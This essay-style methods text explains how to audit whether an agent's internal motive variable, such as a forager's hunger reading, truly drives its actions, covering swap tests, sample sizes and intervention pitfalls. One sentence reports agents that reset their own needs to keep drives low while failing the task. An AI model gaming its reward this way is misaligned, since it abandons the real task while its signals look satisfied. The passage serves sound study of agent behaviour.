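A fixed rule takes over if h_eff is above 0.8, the agent is in the patch and the rule has not fired in the last 10 steps. The rule moves the agent up, down, left or right at random. The control value then jumps towards 1 and shrinks by 0.5% per step. When the rule does not fire, a DQN chooses the action using only the agent's position.

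Reading the symbol therefore explains why the rule fired, but not the direction of the move, which is random. It also does not explain any of the DQN's choices, because helplessness is not an input to the DQN. In a swap test, lowering h from 0.9 to 0.1 in the patch could cancel a random move, while changing it anywhere else would have no effect.

The rule also fires rarely. If c reaches 1, it takes about 320 steps to fall below 0.2, and until then h_eff cannot exceed 0.8. Episodes last at most 500 steps, so under these settings the symbol determines at most about two actions per episode. The DQN's ordinary exploration produces far more random moves during training, about one in ten even at its lowest rate.

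Agents with the full circuit usually reached the goal, whereas the two baseline agents almost never did. But the circuit also includes the patch's location, which the baselines lack. A fairer test of the helplessness signal would trigger the same number of random moves in the patch, but at arbitrary times. Shahid suggests that the moves restore the agent's belief that its actions matter. But the DQN doesn't receive the control value, so any such effect would have to come from the new experience it trains on.

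### When the log and the swap test disagree

The following audit uses invented numbers. An auditor logs 1,000 decisions a forager made beside a bush, and counts the forager as hungry when its energy reading is below 50.

| Energy reading | Ate | Walked on |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 480 | 20 |
| 50 or above | 30 | 470 |

The action matches the reading in 950 of 1,000 cases. The auditor then reruns each decision with the reading moved to the other side of 50 and everything else unchanged, including the network's memory and the random numbers that select the action. Only 30 actions change. If the reading alone had produced the pattern in the log, the forager would eat 96% of the time at low readings and 6% at high ones, and the swaps would have changed about 900 actions.

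Both results can be correct if the forager uses a learned proxy, such as its step count, that correlates with the reading in normal operation but stays the same when the reading is swapped.

The log lets the auditor predict when the forager will eat, as long as conditions stay the same. The swap test shows that changing the energy reading is a poor way to control the forager. Setting the reading to 100 would rarely stop a meal, so the explanation "it ate because its energy reading was low" is wrong for most entries in the log.

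A forager that ignores its hunger and eats at every bush would also show a 95% match if it was hungry in 950 of the 1,000 cases.

Suppose 24 of the 30 changed actions come from the 30 decisions made when energy was below 10. Reliance is then 80% in these emergencies and under 1% elsewhere, a difference that the overall figure of 3% doesn't show.

The direction of each change matters too. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026), which audits robots that use memory, notes that two different actions can both move towards the same tray. It therefore measures correct choices separately from changed actions. A pair of tests counts as fully reliable only if each version of the memory leads to the right choice under every random seed. If half of the forager's 30 changes went the wrong way, so that it started eating when the reading showed it was full, the swaps would be poor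 evidence that it responds to hunger.

### Carrying out the audit

The auditor should settle the plan before collecting data. *When Is a Learned Command Adapter Worth It?* (2026) sets out a protocol for walking robots whose policy weights are fixed. Auditors declare in advance which interventions they will make, what counts as an independent case and how many cases they need. Their conclusions then cover only those interventions. For example, a test that scales a robot's commands up and down doesn't show how the robot responds to changes of heading. Similarly, a test of the forager's energy reading doesn't show how it responds to its water reading.

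The log must contain everything needed to repeat a decision: the camera image, both internal readings, the contents of memory, the random seed and the action probabilities. The auditor first reruns the decisions with nothing changed. If any action differs, the log is incomplete, and differences in later tests could have the same cause.

The auditor takes replacement readings for the swaps from other decisions in similar scenes. If the forager has memory, the auditor should also shift every reading in the episode by the same amount, because earlier readings may outweigh a single changed one.

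*ReplayLens* (2026) deals with a similar problem in agents that store their past actions and results. It changes the stored records while keeping the agent and its next task fixed. As a control, it renames the options in both the history and the new menu, which should not affect a choice that doesn't depend on names. Renaming them in the history alone attaches each result to a different option, so it is not a neutral change.

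The next scenes to test are those where the motive and the other cues conflict. For example, the forager might have eaten ten steps ago but have an energy of 10 because the ground was steep. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) provides a way to calculate how much such scenes add, by showing that the weight of a negative result depends on how much more likely it is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a forager that relies on its reading would change its action in 90% of swaps in conflict scenes but only 10% in ordinary ones, and a motive-blind forager never would. One unchanged action in a conflict scene then cuts the odds of reliance by a factor of 10. In ordinary scenes, the same reduction takes 22 unchanged actions.

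The auditor should repeat the tests on copies saved during training. Gerigk and colleagues tracked their robots' language share this way. Without task scrubbing, the share rose too little or fell during training.

Finally, the audit needs a comparison with an input that certainly matters, such as the position of the bush. If altering the energy reading changes 30 of 1,000 actions, and moving the bush from left to right also changes only 30, the test is probably too insensitive to detect reliance on anything. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep-learning theory, also recommends intervening on unrelated parts of a network. For the forager, this could be an input that carries no useful information. If moving the bush changes 870 actions and altering the useless input changes 2, the 30 changes from the energy reading indicate a weak but real effect.

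### How many swaps are enough

If swaps change the action at a true rate p, the chance that n independent swaps all leave it unchanged is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 swaps produce no change, the auditor can conclude that swaps cause a change at most about 1% of the time. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this "rule of 3" in drug safety, where it gives an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no trial patient had.

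*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives the exact number of cases needed. If δ is the accepted chance of error,

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\!\big(1/(1-p)\big)}$$

An auditor who wants 95% confidence that the limits for ten types of scene all hold can use a tenth of δ for each limit. The table assumes that no action changes.

| Rate to rule out | Swaps for one type of scene | Swaps for each of ten types |
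|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 51 |
| 5% | 59 | 104 |
| 1% | 299 | 528 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,296 |

The upper limit is valid only if the swaps are roughly independent, and neighbouring decisions rarely are. Suppose 1,000 unchanged decisions come from 20 episodes, and decisions within an episode always give the same result. The auditor then effectively has 20 cases, so the upper limit is 14% instead of 0.3%.

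When an auditor evaluates a training method, each trained network counts as one case, no matter how many times it is tested. None of the 12 networks with Fumarola and Ruan's full design ignored its mood, but with so few cases, the design's true failure rate could still be as high as 22% (the 95% upper confidence bound).

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before interpreting a count of zero. The same question applies to an audit that finds no changes in behavior. Changing the energy reading from 60 to 62 in 300 scenes would satisfy the formula, but even a forager that relies on the reading would probably behave the same at both values.

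### Changes that do not show reliance

An implausible input can disturb a network that normally makes little use of that input. If the energy scale stops at 100, a reading of 300 might change the forager's action simply because it is so extreme. A reading within the scale can also be implausible in context, such as 95 after a long walk without food.

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) measures how large this effect can be. Exchanging values freely between cases can create "impossible data", such as a retired child. In a linear model of house prices with interaction terms, free exchanges gave one variable an importance of about 220, compared with 0.72 when only realistic combinations were allowed. In a neural network, free exchanges made another variable look about four times as important as realistic ones did, while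 a random forest showed much less distortion. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) offers a statistical test that detects when unrealistic combinations have made such scores unreliable.

An auditor cannot avoid unusual combinations altogether, because a conflict scene is designed to be one. The auditor can still check whether behavior changes in the expected direction. A forager that relies on its energy reading should eat more often after the reading drops and less often after it rises. If it behaves erratically in both cases, it is more likely reacting to an unfamiliar input.

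Editing activity inside the network carries a further risk. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common editing methods often produce internal states that the network does not reach on its own. This can be harmless if the difference does not affect later layers, but it can also produce the expected action through a hidden pathway that the network never normally uses. Editing the forager's internal hunger signal might then send it to the bush even though that signal plays no part in its normal eating.

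In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers could detect when an edit to a model's internal activity changes its answer through a normally inactive pathway. They planted pathways in four language models that stayed inactive on every test prompt, edited the models' activity to change their answers, and then switched the pathways off to see which successful edits had depended on them. The distance between the edited state and its nearest normal neighbour was a poor guide to which edits these were, and it did worse than chance on a task about gendered pronouns. Limiting later activity to its normal range worked better, but became unreliable when the planted pathway itself stayed within that range.

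Such false successes may be rare in practice. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on activity outside the normal range. The share was about 30% in one test of a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, but in that test an algorithm had searched for an edit that worked while avoiding the directions most likely to carry the real signal. An auditor who changes the forager's energy input to a plausible value, without searching for a value that works, has less reason to worry about false successes.

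### Influences that a swap test misses

Two inputs that carry the same information can hide each other's effects. Suppose the forager eats if *either* its energy reading or its step count indicates hunger.

| Energy reading | Step count | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | Eats |
| Full | Hungry | Eats |
| Hungry | Full | Eats |
| Full | Full | Walks on |

In a hungry forager, changing the reading to "full" has no effect because the count still triggers eating. Changing only the count has no effect either. Changing both stops the meal, so an auditor who changed only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. In a full forager, changing the reading to "hungry" is enough to make it eat. The auditor should therefore swap in both directions, report the results for each direction separately, and also change the two inputs together.

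Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found the same asymmetry in GPT-2's attention heads, small units that move information between words. The model's task was to complete a sentence with the right name. Putting one head's normal activity into a run on an altered sentence raised the score for the right name by 2.58, but replacing that head's activity in a normal run lowered it by only 0.29. Another head's contribution grew from 0.05 to 0.31 after the researchers disabled the main group of heads for the task, so testing that head alone would have understated its role as a backup.

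Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the interaction as the effect of removing a component from a normal run minus the effect of adding it to an altered one. In the table, removing the hunger reading changes nothing and adding it makes the agent eat, so with eating as 1 and walking on as 0, the interaction is −1. They also prove an upper limit on the interaction's size, and this limit shrinks as the original and replacement values get closer. Smaller swaps reduce this distortion but may not change an action.

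Keeping swaps plausible can also hide an influence. If the forager's step count predicts its energy to within 2 points, plausible replacements for a reading of 30 lie only between about 28 and 32, and none of them would stop a hungry forager from eating. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that restricted swaps can greatly underestimate the importance of correlated inputs. Like a retraining test, restricted swaps estimate how much accuracy a model would lose if researchers retrained it without the input.

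Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the importance of an input that a formula always multiplies by 1. Its importance was 0.167 when it was independent of the other inputs and 0.033 when it had a correlation of 0.9 with one of them, although the formula used it the same way in both cases. For the forager, the auditor can widen the range of plausible readings by varying how fast energy falls in the simulation, so that the same step count occurs with many energy levels.

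A swap test cannot detect a motive that acted only through reward. Suppose designers train one forager with a drive that counts energy shortages double and another with a drive that weights energy and water equally. The first might learn a route with more bushes and follow it whatever its readings are. Swapping the energy reading changes nothing in either forager, yet the difference in drives explains why their routes differ. To discover this, the auditor has to retrain foragers with different drives. Even if the current energy reading has no influence on any step, it would be false to say that hunger had no effect on the route during training.

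### Reasons to read the variable anyway

Reading the variable means recording one number per step, with no reruns, so designers can do it throughout deployment, when a full swap test would be impractical. They can also track how well the reading matches behaviour. If the match falls from 95% to 70% after the forager moves to steeper ground, a learned proxy may have stopped working, and designers have reason to repeat the swap tests.

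The log can also reveal faults in the motive system. Metoyer's agents kept their drives low by resetting their own needs while failing at the task, and a log of the drive next to the task score would show this. Metoyer also reports a smaller fault, in which opening a door did not relieve the agent's need during the first episode in each of 16 parallel copies of the game, because the event detector had started before the first maze loaded. Anyone comparing the need with the door's state could have noticed this without knowing whether the policy used the need.

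Reading the motive variable is most informative when a fixed rule acts on it. If the designers' override sends the forager to a bush whenever its energy drops below 20, an auditor can explain a trip from a reading of 19 and a record that the override fired. The auditor then only has to check that the rule works as written.

An audit of a motive variable can explain only what the variable's rule determines. *Gubernaut* (2026) describes a controller that uses fixed rules to regulate a language-model agent under verbal attack. The controller's arousal level, which runs from 0 to 1, falls once the attacker apologises. In one test with a GPT model, it fell from 0.293 to 0.222 and then to 0.142. These numbers give the controller's exact state, but *Gubernaut* treats the replies' reactivity, as rated by judges, as a separate quantity. Its highest-priority next experiment is to replace the controller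 with a constant instruction to stay calm. If the replies were just as calm, the falling arousal level would not be needed to explain them.
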